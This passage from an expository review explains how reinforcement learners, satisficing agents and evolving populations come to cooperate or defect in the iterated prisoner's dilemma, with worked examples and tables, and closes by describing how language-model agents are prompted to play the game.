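Compte then made the payoffs random. Each agent receives either 5 points or nothing, and 5 is more likely when more agents cooperate. An agent that cooperates has 2.5 points deducted. The average payoffs are T = 2.5, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. In one version both agents receive the same draw, and in the other each gets a separate draw. The table shows how often unbiased agents with α = 0.1 cooperated with each other.

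| ε | Mutual cooperation, shared draws | Mutual cooperation, separate draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 48% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 23% | 8% |
| 0.15 | 15% | 9% |
| 0.2 | 8% | 7% |
| 0.25 | 6% | 6% |

When the agents share draws, a run of bad luck during mutual defection lowers both agents' values of D, so they can switch to C at the same time without first both trying C at random in the same round. More exploration makes this less likely because CD and DC rounds make their values diverge.

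At least one agent comes to prefer C sooner with separate draws than with shared draws. At ε = 0.1, starting from mutual defection, this took a median of 17 rounds with separate draws and 23 with shared draws (the averages were 23 and 36). But the other agent was usually still defecting, so the attempt to cooperate failed. Compte found that cooperative phases lasted about equally long in both versions and became shorter with more exploration. Separate draws mainly lengthened the defecting phases, especially when ε was low.

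Most of this difference disappeared when the agents were biased. Both versions had equilibria with biases of 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08, and the payoffs were similar. When both agents had a bias of 0.06, they averaged 1.77 points with shared draws and 1.78 with separate ones. But agents had little incentive to be the first to adopt a bias. With separate draws, the best bias against an unbiased partner raised an agent's payoff only from 1.12 to 1.15.

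Compte found the same effect in a market with two sellers and seven possible prices. Unbiased learners both charged the lowest price 60% of the time and earned about 2.25 each. Learners with the equilibrium bias towards higher prices earned about 3.0 each. Sellers would earn 1.97 each if both always charged the lowest price, and 3.53 each if they maximized their joint profit.

### When experimentation fades

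All of these agents keep exploring. In *Reinforcement Learning in a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dolgopolov (2021) instead works out how memoryless learners end up playing as their exploration fades to zero. After each round, these learners adjust the value of the move they chose towards the payoff they just received, without adding any value for future rounds.

Agents that experiment in the usual way, by choosing at random with probability ε, always end in mutual defection. To leave it, both agents must try C in the same round, whereas trials of D by one agent are enough to end cooperation. At ε = 0.02, at least one agent plays its lower-valued move in about 2% of rounds, but both do so in only 0.01%. Making ε ten times smaller reduces the first figure about tenfold and the second a hundredfold. Cooperation is temporary and becomes less common in the long run.

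The outcome can be different if agents are less likely to try a move the worse they consider it. Under the logit rule, also called Boltzmann choice, an agent plays its lower-valued move with probability

1/(1 + exp(gap/temperature)),

where the gap is the difference between the two values. At a temperature of 0.5, a gap of 1 point gives a 12% chance of playing the lower-valued move, and a gap of 3 points gives about 0.25%. Experimentation fades as the temperature falls.

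This can make cooperation last longer than defection. Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, both agents are defecting, and lone trials of C have brought its value down to 0. Each agent must overcome a gap of 1 point for them to try C together. If they are cooperating and last valued D at 1 point, only one agent needs to try D, but it must overcome a gap of 2 points. The total gap is 2 points in both cases.

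Dolgopolov's general condition for two identical learners adds up the gaps for every joint trial needed to leave defection. Let c₁ = S be the value of C before the first joint trial. Each trial then moves it a fraction α of the way towards R, and the sum continues until C catches up with D. The agents end up cooperating if

2(P − c₁) + 2(P − c₂) + … < R − P.

If the left side is larger, the agents end up defecting. If the sides are equal, either outcome is possible. The table applies the condition to the usual payoffs and to the shared pool with g = 1.8.

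| Payoffs T, R, P, S | α | Joint trials needed | Left side | Right side | Final outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | Either |
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 0.1 | 4 | 4.63 | 2.00 | Defection |
| 3.8, 3.6, 2, 1.8 | 0.05 | 3 | 0.67 | 1.60 | Cooperation |
| 3.8, 3.6, 2, 1.8 | 0.01 | 12 | 2.50 | 1.60 | Defection |

With the usual payoffs, the tie holds when α is at least 1/3, and slower learners end up defecting. The temptation T does not affect the result. For any payoffs, a low enough α leads to defection, and one slow learner is enough to prevent cooperation. Dolgopolov concludes that an owner choosing a learning rate can never do badly with α = 1, which makes the agent remember only the latest payoff from each move, and that the agent should experiment about as often as its partner. Among Schaefer's learners with memory, by contrast, slower learning made cooperation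 possible with a wider range of payoffs.

Where the condition favors cooperation, cooperation is stable in the limit, but the agents could take an extremely long time to reach it. With the usual payoffs and a temperature of 0.1, two agents that value C at 0 and D at 1 both play C about once in 485 million rounds. Lowering the temperature too quickly would leave the agents with whatever behavior they had at the time.

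If the temperature stays fixed, cooperation can look stable for a long time before it breaks down. Suppose an agent with α = 0.1 values C at 3 and D at 1, and its partner always cooperates. Every trial of D earns 5 points, and after seven trials D has the higher value. At a temperature of 0.5, seven trials take about 110 rounds on average. At 0.25 they take about 3,800, because the agent very rarely tries D at first. With two learners, either one can start the shift to defection, and each agent's trials of D also lower the value its partner assigns to C. If both eventually estimated their payoffs accurately at a temperature of 0.5, each would cooperate in only about 10% of rounds.

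## Learning agents that settle for a satisfactory payoff

A satisficing agent compares its latest payoff with an aspiration level A, rather than comparing its two moves with each other. It keeps its move if the payoff was at least A and otherwise changes it. According to *Learning To Cooperate in a Social Dilemma* (Stimpson and Goodrich, 2003), Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisficing" to mean "good enough", often describing an agent that searches its options until one exceeds its aspiration level.

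A satisficing agent needs to know only its own last move and what it earned. It never calculates the best possible payoff, whereas the tolerance η of equilibrium theory measures a shortfall from that payoff.

### Ten rounds from mutual defection

The aspiration level usually adapts to experience. After each round,

new A = (1 − h) × old A + h × payoff,

where h, between 0 and 1, sets the speed of adjustment. The table follows three pairs with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and h = 0.1. Both agents in a pair start with the same A, and each compares its payoff with A before updating it.

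| Round | Start at A = 2 | A after round | Start at A = 0.5 | A after round | Start at A = 4 | A after round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DD | 1.90 | DD | 0.55 | DD | 3.70 |
| 2 | CC | 2.01 | DD | 0.60 | CC | 3.63 |
| 3 | CC | 2.11 | DD | 0.64 | DD | 3.37 |
| 4 | CC | 2.20 | DD | 0.67 | CC | 3.33 |
| 5 | CC | 2.28 | DD | 0.70 | DD | 3.10 |
| 6 | CC | 2.35 | DD | 0.73 | CC | 3.09 |
| 7 | CC | 2.42 | DD | 0.76 | DD | 2.88 |
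| 8 | CC | 2.47 | DD | 0.78 | CC | 2.89 |
| 9 | CC | 2.53 | DD | 0.81 | CC | 2.90 |
| 10 | CC | 2.57 | DD | 0.83 | CC | 2.91 |

The pair that starts with an aspiration of 2 gets only 1 point from DD, so both agents switch to C and stay there. The pair that starts at 0.5 never leaves DD because 1 point is enough. For the pair that starts at 4, even the 3 points from mutual cooperation are too few, so the agents alternate between DD and CC. Their average payoff of 2 points lowers A until 3 points are enough. Identical agents that start at DD end up cooperating permanently if their initial aspiration is above 1 and defecting permanently otherwise, whatever the value of h.

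In *Evolution of cooperation facilitated by reinforcement learning with adaptive aspiration levels*, Tanabe and Masuda (2011) divide agents with fixed aspirations into five types. The table applies this division to the usual payoffs.

| Fixed aspiration | When the agent changes its move | Two copies starting from DD |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Never | Stay in DD |
| Between 0 and 1 | After earning 0 | Stay in DD |
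| Between 1 and 3 | After earning 0 or 1 | Cooperate from round 2 |
| Between 3 and 5 | After earning anything but 5 | Alternate between CC and DD |
| Above 5 | After every round | Alternate between CC and DD |

An agent in the third row plays Win-Stay, Lose-Shift. An agent with a changing aspiration level can therefore reach that strategy from any other row, without the million rounds that Q-learners with memory may need.

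### High starting aspirations and slow adjustment

Stimpson, Goodrich and Walters (2001), in *Satisficing and Learning Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, analyzed the rule with deterministic updates. They concluded, as Stimpson and Goodrich summarize it, that satisficing can lead to mutual cooperation under a broad variety of conditions.

Stimpson and Goodrich then extended the rule to games with more agents and more moves. Each agent divides M units between a selfish goal and a group goal, and a dissatisfied agent picks its next move at random from all those available. With two agents and one unit each, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Under the settings of their main tests, its payoffs would be T = 1.25, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.25. Aspirations started between 1.5 and 2, higher than any payoff, and h was 0.05 or 0.01.

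Across 500 games, two satisficing agents averaged close to the full cooperative payoff when M was small, and somewhat less as M rose to 20. Q-learners in the two-move game usually ended in mutual defection and occasionally cooperated. Satisficing worked less well in larger groups. With ten agents and a moderate number of moves, the average payoff fell towards half the cooperative level.

High aspirations help because at first no payoff satisfies the agents, so they keep trying moves while their aspirations fall. Slow adjustment gives them time to find CC before they become content with DD. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two agents that have aspirations between 1 and 3 and choose at random when dissatisfied take eight rounds on average to get from DD to CC. At h = 0.01, an aspiration of 2 can't fall below about 1.85 in eight rounds.

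### What random shocks to aspirations do

Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998) proved that agents can learn to cooperate even if their aspirations don't start high. In their model, a dissatisfied agent changes its move with a probability that depends on how far its payoff fell short of its aspiration. Aspirations follow past payoffs but occasionally receive a small random shock. If aspirations adjust slowly enough and shocks are rare enough, both agents eventually cooperate most of the time.

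Without shocks, two agents that have settled at DD with aspirations of 1 would stay there. Suppose h = 0.01 and a shock raises the first agent's aspiration to 1.05. If dissatisfied agents always change their moves, play continues as follows:

1. The first agent finds 1 point unsatisfactory and changes to C.
2. It earns 0 and returns to D. Its partner earns 5, which raises the partner's aspiration from 1 to 1.04.
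3. Both agents now have aspirations of about 1.04, so mutual defection dissatisfies both and they change to C together.

A downward shock has no effect at DD or CC, because an agent that demands less remains satisfied. An upward shock can also disrupt cooperation by making an agent dissatisfied with 3 points. But both agents' aspirations are still far above 1 at that point, and once the shock has worn off, only CC satisfies both. Slow adjustment is essential here too, because aspirations that fell quickly could reach 1 before the agents returned to CC. The theorem concerns the long run, and the rarer the shocks, the longer a pair at DD waits for one.

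An agent that sometimes repeats an unsatisfactory move also does better against Tit for Tat. Starting from DD with an aspiration of 2, an agent that always changes its move after a disappointment cycles through CD, DC and DD, averaging 2 points a round. It never plays C twice in a row, so it never restores cooperation with Tit for Tat. If it occasionally repeats C after earning 0, it reaches CC, where the payoff satisfies it.

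### Meeting in CC by chance

In Macy and Flache's 2002 model, agents adjust their probability of cooperating, while their aspirations can stay fixed. An agent becomes more likely to repeat a move if it is satisfied with the result, and less likely if it is dissatisfied. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts (2008) replicated this model in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas*, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and an aspiration of 2.

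A learning rate l sets the size of the steps. With these payoffs, the rule comes down to two cases:

- After CC or DD, each agent's p moves l/2 of the way towards 1.
- After CD or DC, each agent's p falls by the fraction l.

On average, p moves towards 0.37, where both agents cooperate in only about 13% of rounds. Around this point they change moves more or less at random. A run of matching moves can raise p, which makes another CC more likely. With l = 1/2 and p = 0.9, the chance that neither agent ever defects again is about 44%. Given enough time, the pair is certain to end up cooperating.

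Larger steps bring this about much sooner. Raising p from 0.37 to 0.85 takes five matching rounds in a row at l = 1/2, but about 45 at l = 1/16. Even from p = 0.9, the chance of unbroken cooperation at l = 1/16 is only about 0.1%. In simulations by Izquierdo and colleagues, nearly all pairs with l = 1/2 were cooperating after 512 rounds, while p was still close to 0.37 after two million rounds in pairs with l = 1/16. Fast learning helps here because it changes the agent's choice of move, whereas the slow adjustment that Karandikar and colleagues need applies to the agent's standard of satisfaction.

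If the agents keep making errors, cooperation is no longer certain. At l = 1/2, one mistaken D by either agent cuts both agents' p from nearly 1 to about 0.5. If each agent errs in 0.1% of rounds, this happens about once in 500 rounds, and the pair usually recovers quickly. At l = 1/4, p falls only to about 0.75, but Izquierdo and colleagues found that the pair then usually took many rounds to return to steady cooperation.

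Errors do more harm when the fixed aspiration is below P. With an aspiration of 0.5, both CC and DD satisfy the agents. Without errors, about 70% of pairs that started from p = 0.9 and l = 1/2 settled into cooperation. The simulations suggested that with errors, only mutual defection would last in the long run. As with Dolgopolov's learners, one agent alone can end mutual cooperation, while ending mutual defection takes both.

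### How an error can raise aspirations

If aspirations can rise, the same kind of error can end mutual defection. The pair that started at A = 0.5 had reached 0.83 by round 10. The table shows what happens if the first agent plays C by mistake in round 11.

| Round | Moves | First agent's A | Second agent's A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | DD | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 11 | CD (error) | 0.74 | 1.24 |
| 12 | DD | 0.77 | 1.22 |
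| 13 | DC | 1.19 | 1.10 |
| 14 | DD | 1.17 | 1.09 |
| 15 | CC | 1.36 | 1.28 |

After receiving 5 points, the second agent is no longer satisfied with 1 point, so it tries C in round 13. This gives the first agent 5 points. Both aspirations are then above 1, and the agents cooperate from round 15.

Tanabe and Masuda show that a single error can end mutual defection between two agents whose aspirations have settled near P only if (P − S)/(T − P) is less than (1 − h)². If h is too high, the second agent's aspiration falls back to P or below when it tries cooperating and earns 0. With the usual payoffs, h must be below 0.5. With Tanabe and Masuda's payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 0, it must be below about 0.18, because earning 0 lowers an aspiration by more than with the usual payoffs and earning 5 raises it by less.

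### Opponents that take advantage

Crandall and Goodrich (2008), in *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning*, require that a robust learner do well with partners inclined to cooperate and not be exploited by hostile ones. A satisficing agent meets the second requirement in the simplest case. Suppose it has been cooperating, with A = 3 and h = 0.1, when its partner begins to defect in every round. The agent alternates between C and D for 15 rounds while its aspiration falls, then defects from round 16 onwards. Compared with continued cooperation, the partner gains 2 points in total over those 15 rounds, earning 47, but loses 2 points in every round after that.

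Stimpson and Goodrich prove that, under certain conditions, their satisficing agent very probably learns to defect against opponents that always defect. They infer that even clever opponents are unlikely to exploit the agent, though a coalition might manipulate it.

A single opponent can keep the agent from settling on D by timing its moves. If the opponent repeatedly plays D, D, C, the agent earns 0, 1 and 3 points in turn. The 3 points keep the agent's aspiration above 1, so it returns to C each time. The agent averages 1.33 points and the opponent averages 3, which is what the opponent would earn from steady cooperation. A patient opponent therefore gains nothing from this with the usual payoffs, but if T were 5.5, it would average 3.17 and could profit indefinitely.

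The agent can also settle for a lower payoff than it could get. If its partner always cooperates and its aspiration is at most 3, it keeps cooperating for 3 points and never tries D, which would earn it 5.

### Two agents with unequal aspirations

Suppose two agents are both defecting, one starts at A = 2 and the other at A = 0.5, and h = 0.1. The first agent tries C in rounds 2 and 4 and earns nothing in either, but its partner's gains raise the partner's aspiration to 1.40, and both cooperate from round 6. By then the first agent has earned 3 points and its partner 13. If the first agent had started at 1.1 instead, its aspiration would have fallen below 1 after the first failed attempt, leaving both agents satisfied with DD.

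A high aspiration helps an agent against a partner that is already willing to cooperate. If the agents start with aspirations of 4 and 2, they repeat CC, DC and DD, because the first agent is dissatisfied with 3 points and defects. Lasting cooperation begins only in round 26, when the first agent's aspiration has dropped below 3. By then the first agent has earned 73 points and its partner 33. Tanabe and Masuda likewise find that when at least one aspiration is above R, the more demanding agent exploits the other in early rounds. But two agents with high aspirations earn less than two that start between P and R, which cooperate almost at once.

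### Learners among agents that do not learn

To see whether adjustable aspirations would spread, Tanabe and Masuda simulated populations of 500 agents. Every agent played 200 rounds against each of the others, starting with D and making the wrong move 2% of the time. Then one of two randomly chosen agents, usually the lower scorer, copied the other's starting aspiration and h with small random changes. Initially, all aspirations were below S and h was zero, so no agent learned.

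A lone learner has no advantage in such a population, because no other agent responds to its attempts to cooperate. Two learners can do better, since errors raise their aspirations until they cooperate with each other. But each also meets 498 agents that don't learn, so with payoffs of 4 for mutual cooperation and 2 for mutual defection, the benefit is at most about 0.004 points a round on average. Learning still spread. Only one agent copies another in each generation, and over five runs the average h passed 0.1 after about 25,700 generations and the average starting aspiration passed P after about 376,000. Agents then began their games with aspirations that led to cooperation from the second round.

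The analysis predicts that, without learning, aspirations would rise only as far as P. An agent with a fixed aspiration just above P plays Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, which scores poorly against partners that keep defecting. Learners avoid this barrier because even those with low aspirations can come to cooperate during a game.

Once most agents start with aspirations between P and R, learning makes almost no difference to their scores. It can slightly lower the score of an agent that starts near P, because its aspiration may sink below P before its partner is ready to cooperate. When Tanabe and Masuda deducted an amount proportional to h from agents' scores, learning first spread and then declined, leaving a cooperative population that learned little. If the deduction was too large, learning sometimes did not spread far enough for cooperation to follow.

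The error rate also has to be moderate. With no errors, learners whose aspirations start below P never leave mutual defection. Cooperation took longer to evolve at a 5% error rate than at 2%. At 10%, agents with aspirations just below P could invade a population of Win-Stay, Lose-Shift players, so cooperation would not last.

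## Mistakes and simple rules in evolving populations

When agents copy successful strategies, a limit on rationality must both help a pair cooperate and score well against whatever strategies are common at the time. Companies create such a population when they replace weak programs with copies of better ones. People also copy strategies. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which imitation accounted for about 62% of strategic choices.

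Suppose a few Tit for Tat agents join a population of Always Defect agents, and every agent plays ten rounds against every other without errors. A Tit for Tat agent earns 30 points against another Tit for Tat agent and 9 against a defector, while a defector earns 14 against Tit for Tat and 10 against another defector. Tit for Tat therefore scores higher on average only if it makes up more than about 6% of the population. In games of 200 rounds, the threshold falls to about 0.25%. A single Tit for Tat agent among defectors always scores less than they do, so no agent would copy it.

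### Evolutionary stability and the problem of ties

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, any small group of newcomers with a different strategy scores less than the residents. Newcomers and residents both mostly meet residents, so their scores depend mostly on how well each strategy does against the resident one. If the newcomers do worse, they die out. If they do equally well, the resident strategy is stable only if it does better against the newcomers than they do against each other.

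Tit for Tat resists Always Defect, which earns 14 points against it over ten rounds, while Tit for Tat earns 30 against itself. But Tit for Two Tats, which defects only after its partner defects twice in a row, also earns 30 against Tit for Tat and against itself, so its share of the population can grow by chance. The table shows each strategy's points over ten rounds and adds Suspicious Tit for Tat, which defects in round 1 and then copies its partner's last move.

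| Strategy | Against Tit for Tat | Against Tit for Two Tats | Against Suspicious Tit for Tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 30 | 30 | 25 |
| Tit for Two Tats | 30 | 30 | 27 |
| Suspicious Tit for Tat | 25 | 32 | 10 |

If a few Suspicious Tit for Tat agents are present, Tit for Two Tats outscores Tit for Tat because it overlooks the opening defection instead of starting a cycle of retaliation. But a population of Tit for Two Tats isn't stable either, because Suspicious Tit for Tat earns 32 points against it.

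Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, argue that every pure strategy, one without randomness, has this weakness. Without errors, two copies of a pure strategy always produce the same sequence of moves. A newcomer can play the same moves while the game follows that sequence but respond differently if it departs from it. The newcomer then ties with the residents until a third strategy makes a move that the residents never make. Boyd and Lorberbaum concluded that this cast doubt on several of Axelrod's claims about the evolution of reciprocity. According to *Are there really no evolutionarily stable strategies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma?*, a series of papers over the following 15 years confirmed that no strategy is stable when agents have long-term relationships.

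Ties can undermine Always Defect too, even when the agents know which round is last. Lindgren and Verendel studied "Followers", which defect in round 1 but switch to cooperation if their partner cooperated. Among defectors, a Follower scores the same as Always Defect, so Followers can spread by chance. Their spread helps "Convincers", which cooperate in the first two rounds whatever their partner does. If a Convincer and a Follower cooperate from round 2 to the end of a ten-round game, the Convincer earns 27 points. It earns 8 against Always Defect, while a defector would earn 10. Convincers therefore outscore defectors once more than about 11% of the population are Followers.

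Lindgren and Verendel simulated populations in which strategies also mutated at random. Without Convincers and Followers, the population settled on defection if mutations were rare enough. With them, it cycled through different mixtures of strategies across a wide range of payoffs, even at very low mutation rates. Defectors had eliminated cooperation in Nachbar's earlier study, but its populations had no mutation.

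### How errors restore stability

If each move goes wrong with probability e, any sequence of moves can occur. A particular sequence of n rounds has a probability of at least e^(2n), because each of its 2n moves is either intended or an error. At e = 1%, that may be as little as one in a trillion for three rounds. A newcomer that behaves differently after even one sequence will therefore sometimes do so, which normally breaks the tie.

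Boyd's *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989) shows that when agents sometimes make mistakes, a pure strategy can be stable if it is the best reply to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Always Defect meets this condition, because cooperating with an agent that will defect anyway loses points. Ordinary Tit for Tat doesn't, because a patient agent would do better to overlook its partner's accidental defection than to retaliate.

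A modified Tit for Tat does meet the condition. FAO's *Co-operation and limited rationality* describes a version that Robert Sugden published in 1986, which uses the same idea of good standing as Contrite Tit for Tat. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and very rare errors, Contrite Tit for Tat is the best reply to itself after any sequence when δ exceeds 2/3:

- When the rule calls for mutual cooperation, defecting gains 2 points now and costs 3 in the next round, so cooperating is better if 3δ > 2.
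- After its own mistake, an agent that refuses to cooperate gains 1 point now and delays the return to cooperation, which costs 3 points a round later. Accepting the retaliation is better if 3δ > 1.
- After its partner's mistake, retaliating earns 5 points instead of 3 and has no later cost, because the partner accepts it.

Errors thus make cooperation stable without making defection unstable. A population of defectors stays as it is unless enough reciprocators arrive together.

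### From Always Defect to Generous Tit for Tat

Nowak and Sigmund's 1992 simulations covered strategies that respond only to the partner's last move, each with its own probabilities of cooperating after cooperation and after defection. More successful strategies increased their share of the population. Wolfe and Plotkin recount that the populations usually ended at unconditional defection. Occasionally, Tit for Tat helped Generous Tit for Tat to spread, which then resisted defectors.

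The table shows why the order matters. It gives each row strategy's long-run average payoff against each column strategy, assuming payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 in each round, a 1% error rate and q = 1/3 for Generous Tit for Tat.

| Strategy | Against Always Defect | Against Tit for Tat | Against Generous Tit for Tat | Against Always Cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Defect | 1.03 | 1.07 | 2.36 | 4.94 |
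| Tit for Tat | 1.02 | 2.25 | 2.97 | 3.01 |
| Generous Tit for Tat | 0.69 | 2.92 | 2.97 | 3.00 |
| Always Cooperate | 0.04 | 2.96 | 2.97 | 2.99 |

Tit for Tat loses only 0.01 points a round against defectors and gains more than a point against other Tit for Tat players, so it can spread once it makes up about 0.8% of a population of defectors. Generous Tit for Tat loses much more against defectors and needs a share of about 36%, so it can hardly start cooperation by itself.

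Once Tit for Tat is common, it often meets its own copies, and Generous Tit for Tat earns more against those copies than Tit for Tat does. In a population of Tit for Tat and Always Defect, a newcomer playing Generous Tit for Tat outscores Tit for Tat as soon as Tit for Tat's share exceeds about a third. Tit for Tat is therefore good at displacing defectors but loses its place when few of them remain.

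Generous Tit for Tat may not last either. Always Cooperate scores almost exactly as well against Generous Tit for Tat as Generous Tit for Tat does against itself, so unconditional cooperators can spread by chance. If they exceed about 24% of the population, Always Defect scores higher than Generous Tit for Tat and can return. Imhof and Nowak found in 2010 that when mutation keeps supplying new strategies, populations cycle indefinitely between cooperation and defection.

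### Why Win-Stay, Lose-Shift can hold a population

Unlike strategies that respond only to the partner's last move, Win-Stay, Lose-Shift also depends on the agent's own. In 1993, Nowak and Sigmund reported that it outperforms Tit for Tat. Like Generous Tit for Tat, it corrects errors, but it also keeps out unconditional cooperators. With a 1% error rate, Always Cooperate averages 1.52 points against Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, while Win-Stay, Lose-Shift averages 2.95 against itself. Unconditional cooperators therefore cannot spread by drift, which can let defectors back into a generous population.

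With the usual payoffs, Always Defect is a greater threat, but a small change to the rule removes that threat. If the agent cooperates again after mutual defection only 90% of the time, two such agents average 2.94 points against each other, while Always Defect averages 2.88 against them.

Even the modified rule is poor at starting cooperation among defectors. It would outscore them only once it made up about 89% of the population, and the original version would never outscore them. Both need another strategy, such as Tit for Tat, to displace the defectors first.

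### Automata that evolve with errors

In *Coevolution Of Finite Automata With Errors*, Ioannou (2013) found much less cooperation. Each simulation began with 30 random machines of up to eight states. In every generation, each machine played 200 rounds against every other machine and against a copy of itself, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The 20 highest scorers passed unchanged into the next generation. The other ten were copies of machines that had won pairwise comparisons, and each copy had about one random change to its code. Ioannou ran 30 simulations of 500 generations for each error rate.

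The machines made errors of action, errors of perception or both. The table shows the number of simulations, out of 30, that Always Defect won. In the "Both" column, each kind of error occurred independently at the stated rate.

| Error rate | Both | Perception errors only | Action errors only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| 3% | 22 | 11 | 5 |
| 4% | 25 | 19 | 9 |
| 10% | 27 | 26 | 25 |
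| 20% | 29 | 27 | 26 |

When both kinds of error occurred at a rate of 1%, or not at all, various machines won, and all of them responded to their partner's moves. At 2%, which Ioannou treats as the threshold, Always Defect won half of the simulations. The threshold was about 3.9% with perception errors alone and 5.3% with action errors alone. As errors became more frequent, the machines used fewer states, forgave less and answered cooperation with defection more often.

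Ioannou argues that perception errors do more harm than action errors because Always Defect is immune to them. It ignores its partner's moves, so misreading them doesn't change its play, while partners that misread its defections cooperate and lose points. Action errors make Always Defect cooperate by accident. This raises the payoff of two defectors from 1 to about 1.12 at a 4% error rate, which helps explain why perception errors alone led to lower payoffs than both kinds together.

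This explanation is incomplete. In Ioannou's model, a machine's next state depends on its current state and the move it perceives its partner making, not on the move it made. An accidental defection therefore affects later play exactly as if the partner had misread a cooperative move. The two kinds of error differ only in that round's payoffs, which barely changes how common Tit for Tat must be to spread among defectors. At a 4% error rate, it must exceed about 3.5% of the population with perception errors and 3.7% with action errors.

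The same reasoning explains why the threshold is lower when both kinds of error occur. If each occurs independently at a rate of 2%, a machine has a 3.92% chance of perceiving the opposite of what its partner intended, which is close to the threshold for perception errors alone. But this reasoning does not explain the 5.3% threshold for action errors. Action errors add more randomness to the machines' scores, which may make selection less precise.

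### Why the simulations disagree

The disagreement is smaller at low error rates, since Always Defect did not win Ioannou's simulations at 1%. At 2%, Always Defect won half of the simulations, but Ioannou calculates that Tit for Tat outscores it once two of the 30 machines play Tit for Tat. A few reciprocators could therefore start to spread even at that error rate, so Always Defect's wins must have another explanation.

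A more likely obstacle is that Tit for Tat lacked suitable successors. Ioannou's machines can't choose moves at random, so none can play Generous Tit for Tat. They also can't detect their own accidental moves, which rules out Contrite Tit for Tat. They can play Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, but its standard version is vulnerable to Always Defect under the usual payoffs. The missing strategies would have been useful. With 4% action errors, two Generous Tit for Tat agents with q = 1/3 average 2.89 points, while Always Defect earns only 2.43 against them.

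Ioannou reports that higher mutation rates also strongly favored Always Defect. A third of the machines in each generation were mutated copies, and Always Defect's simplicity protects it from mutation. Each machine's code has 25 elements, of which at most four affect the behavior of a one-state machine like Always Defect. Tit for Tat uses seven, so a random change is more likely to damage it.

Similar models have produced different winning strategies. In an earlier version, *Algorithmic Bounded Rationality, Optimality And Noise*, Ioannou and Nompelis (2009) found that errors of 4% led to machines that cooperated for one round and defected for the next four, whatever their partner did. They contrast their results with those of John Miller, who reported in 1996 that imperfect information about the other agent's moves did not drastically hinder cooperation. Whether errors favor cooperation in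 a population therefore depends on which strategies can arise and how often moves go wrong.

### Why a population of noisy learners can cooperate when a pair does not

Agents can also improve their own strategies instead of copying others. Wolfe and Plotkin studied a population of selfish learners with equal learning rates and added small random changes to each strategy update, but not to individual moves. The population came close to Generous Tit for Tat, whereas without this noise it ended at Always Defect.

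Of 1,000 isolated pairs of noisy learners, 98.9% had fallen below 5% cooperation by step 1,240. The rest had started with cooperation rates between 43% and 87% and remained near full cooperation.

Wolfe and Plotkin's formulas suggest why numbers help. Early in learning, all agents lose nearly all their forgiveness, so they almost never cooperate after D. A partner that cooperates after C with probability s then pushes p, the agent's own probability of doing so, up or down in proportion to

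(bs − c)(1 + s)/(1 − ps)²,

where c is the cost of cooperating and b the benefit to the other agent. With b = 1 and c = 1/2, a partner that always defects contributes −0.5. If p and s are both 0.95, the partner contributes about +92, because two such agents keep up cooperation for a long time once it starts. One reciprocating partner thus outweighs about 185 defectors. A group making up little more than 0.5% of the population can therefore sustain its members' reciprocity. As more agents join it, even defectors begin to gain by reciprocating.

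Noise can create such a group. Near Always Defect, the payoffs reduce forgiveness 999 times as fast as reciprocity, so noise can change p relatively freely. At the lower of the two noise levels that Wolfe and Plotkin tested in populations, random changes alone would typically shift p by about 0.3 over 1,000 steps. In a large population, some agents will therefore reach a high p by chance and meet others that have done the same. In a pair, an agent whose partner reciprocates too little has no other partner to make cooperation worthwhile.

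However, the two experiments are not directly comparable. The pairs learned more slowly, and their noise was at most a tenth of that in the populations. Over 1,240 steps, noise that small would typically shift p by only about 0.035. Some of the pairs' failure may therefore be due to weaker noise rather than the lack of other partners.

Differences in learning rates can preserve a reciprocating group without any noise. Slow learners keep a high probability of cooperating after a partner cooperates (p) while fast learners turn to defection, and the slow learners later draw the others back. Wolfe and Plotkin disturbed populations that had reached Generous Tit for Tat, running 500 simulations for each type of population. Populations with varied learning rates always returned to fully reciprocating cooperation, while those with equal rates never did.

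### Occasional very large payoffs

Random noise in payoffs can also affect whether learners cooperate. *Lévy noise promotes cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma game with reinforcement learning* (2022) studied Q-learners whose payoffs included Lévy noise, which is usually small but occasionally very large. The learners cooperated more with Lévy noise than with Gaussian noise, where extreme values are much rarer. The paper attributes this to the way Q-learning accumulates noise over repeated updates. After an agent had defected, its Q-value for cooperating became much higher than its Q-value for defecting, so it tended to switch to cooperation. This gap did not appear with Gaussian noise or without noise.

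## Language-model agents: shorter memory, less reasoning and noisy moves

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. It can play the iterated prisoner's dilemma without special training, because it can read the rules and write a move. Unlike a Q-learner, it keeps no running estimate of what each move earns. Its internal settings stay fixed during the game, so earlier rounds can affect its next move only if they appear in the text it reads.

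### From prompt to move

In most experiments, a control program prompts the language model before every round with the payoff rules, the earlier moves and a request to choose between two neutral labels, such as L and R. The program then finds the move in the model's reply and calculates the payoffs for that round.

Other methods produce a whole strategy. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, asked each model what it would do in the first round and after each of CC, CD, DC and DD. They asked each question 50 times to estimate the probability of cooperating in each situation. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked models to describe a strategy in words, turned the description into Python code and used the code to play the game. They chose this method partly because earlier researchers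 had found that models choosing one move at a time missed simple patterns, such as an opponent copying their moves.

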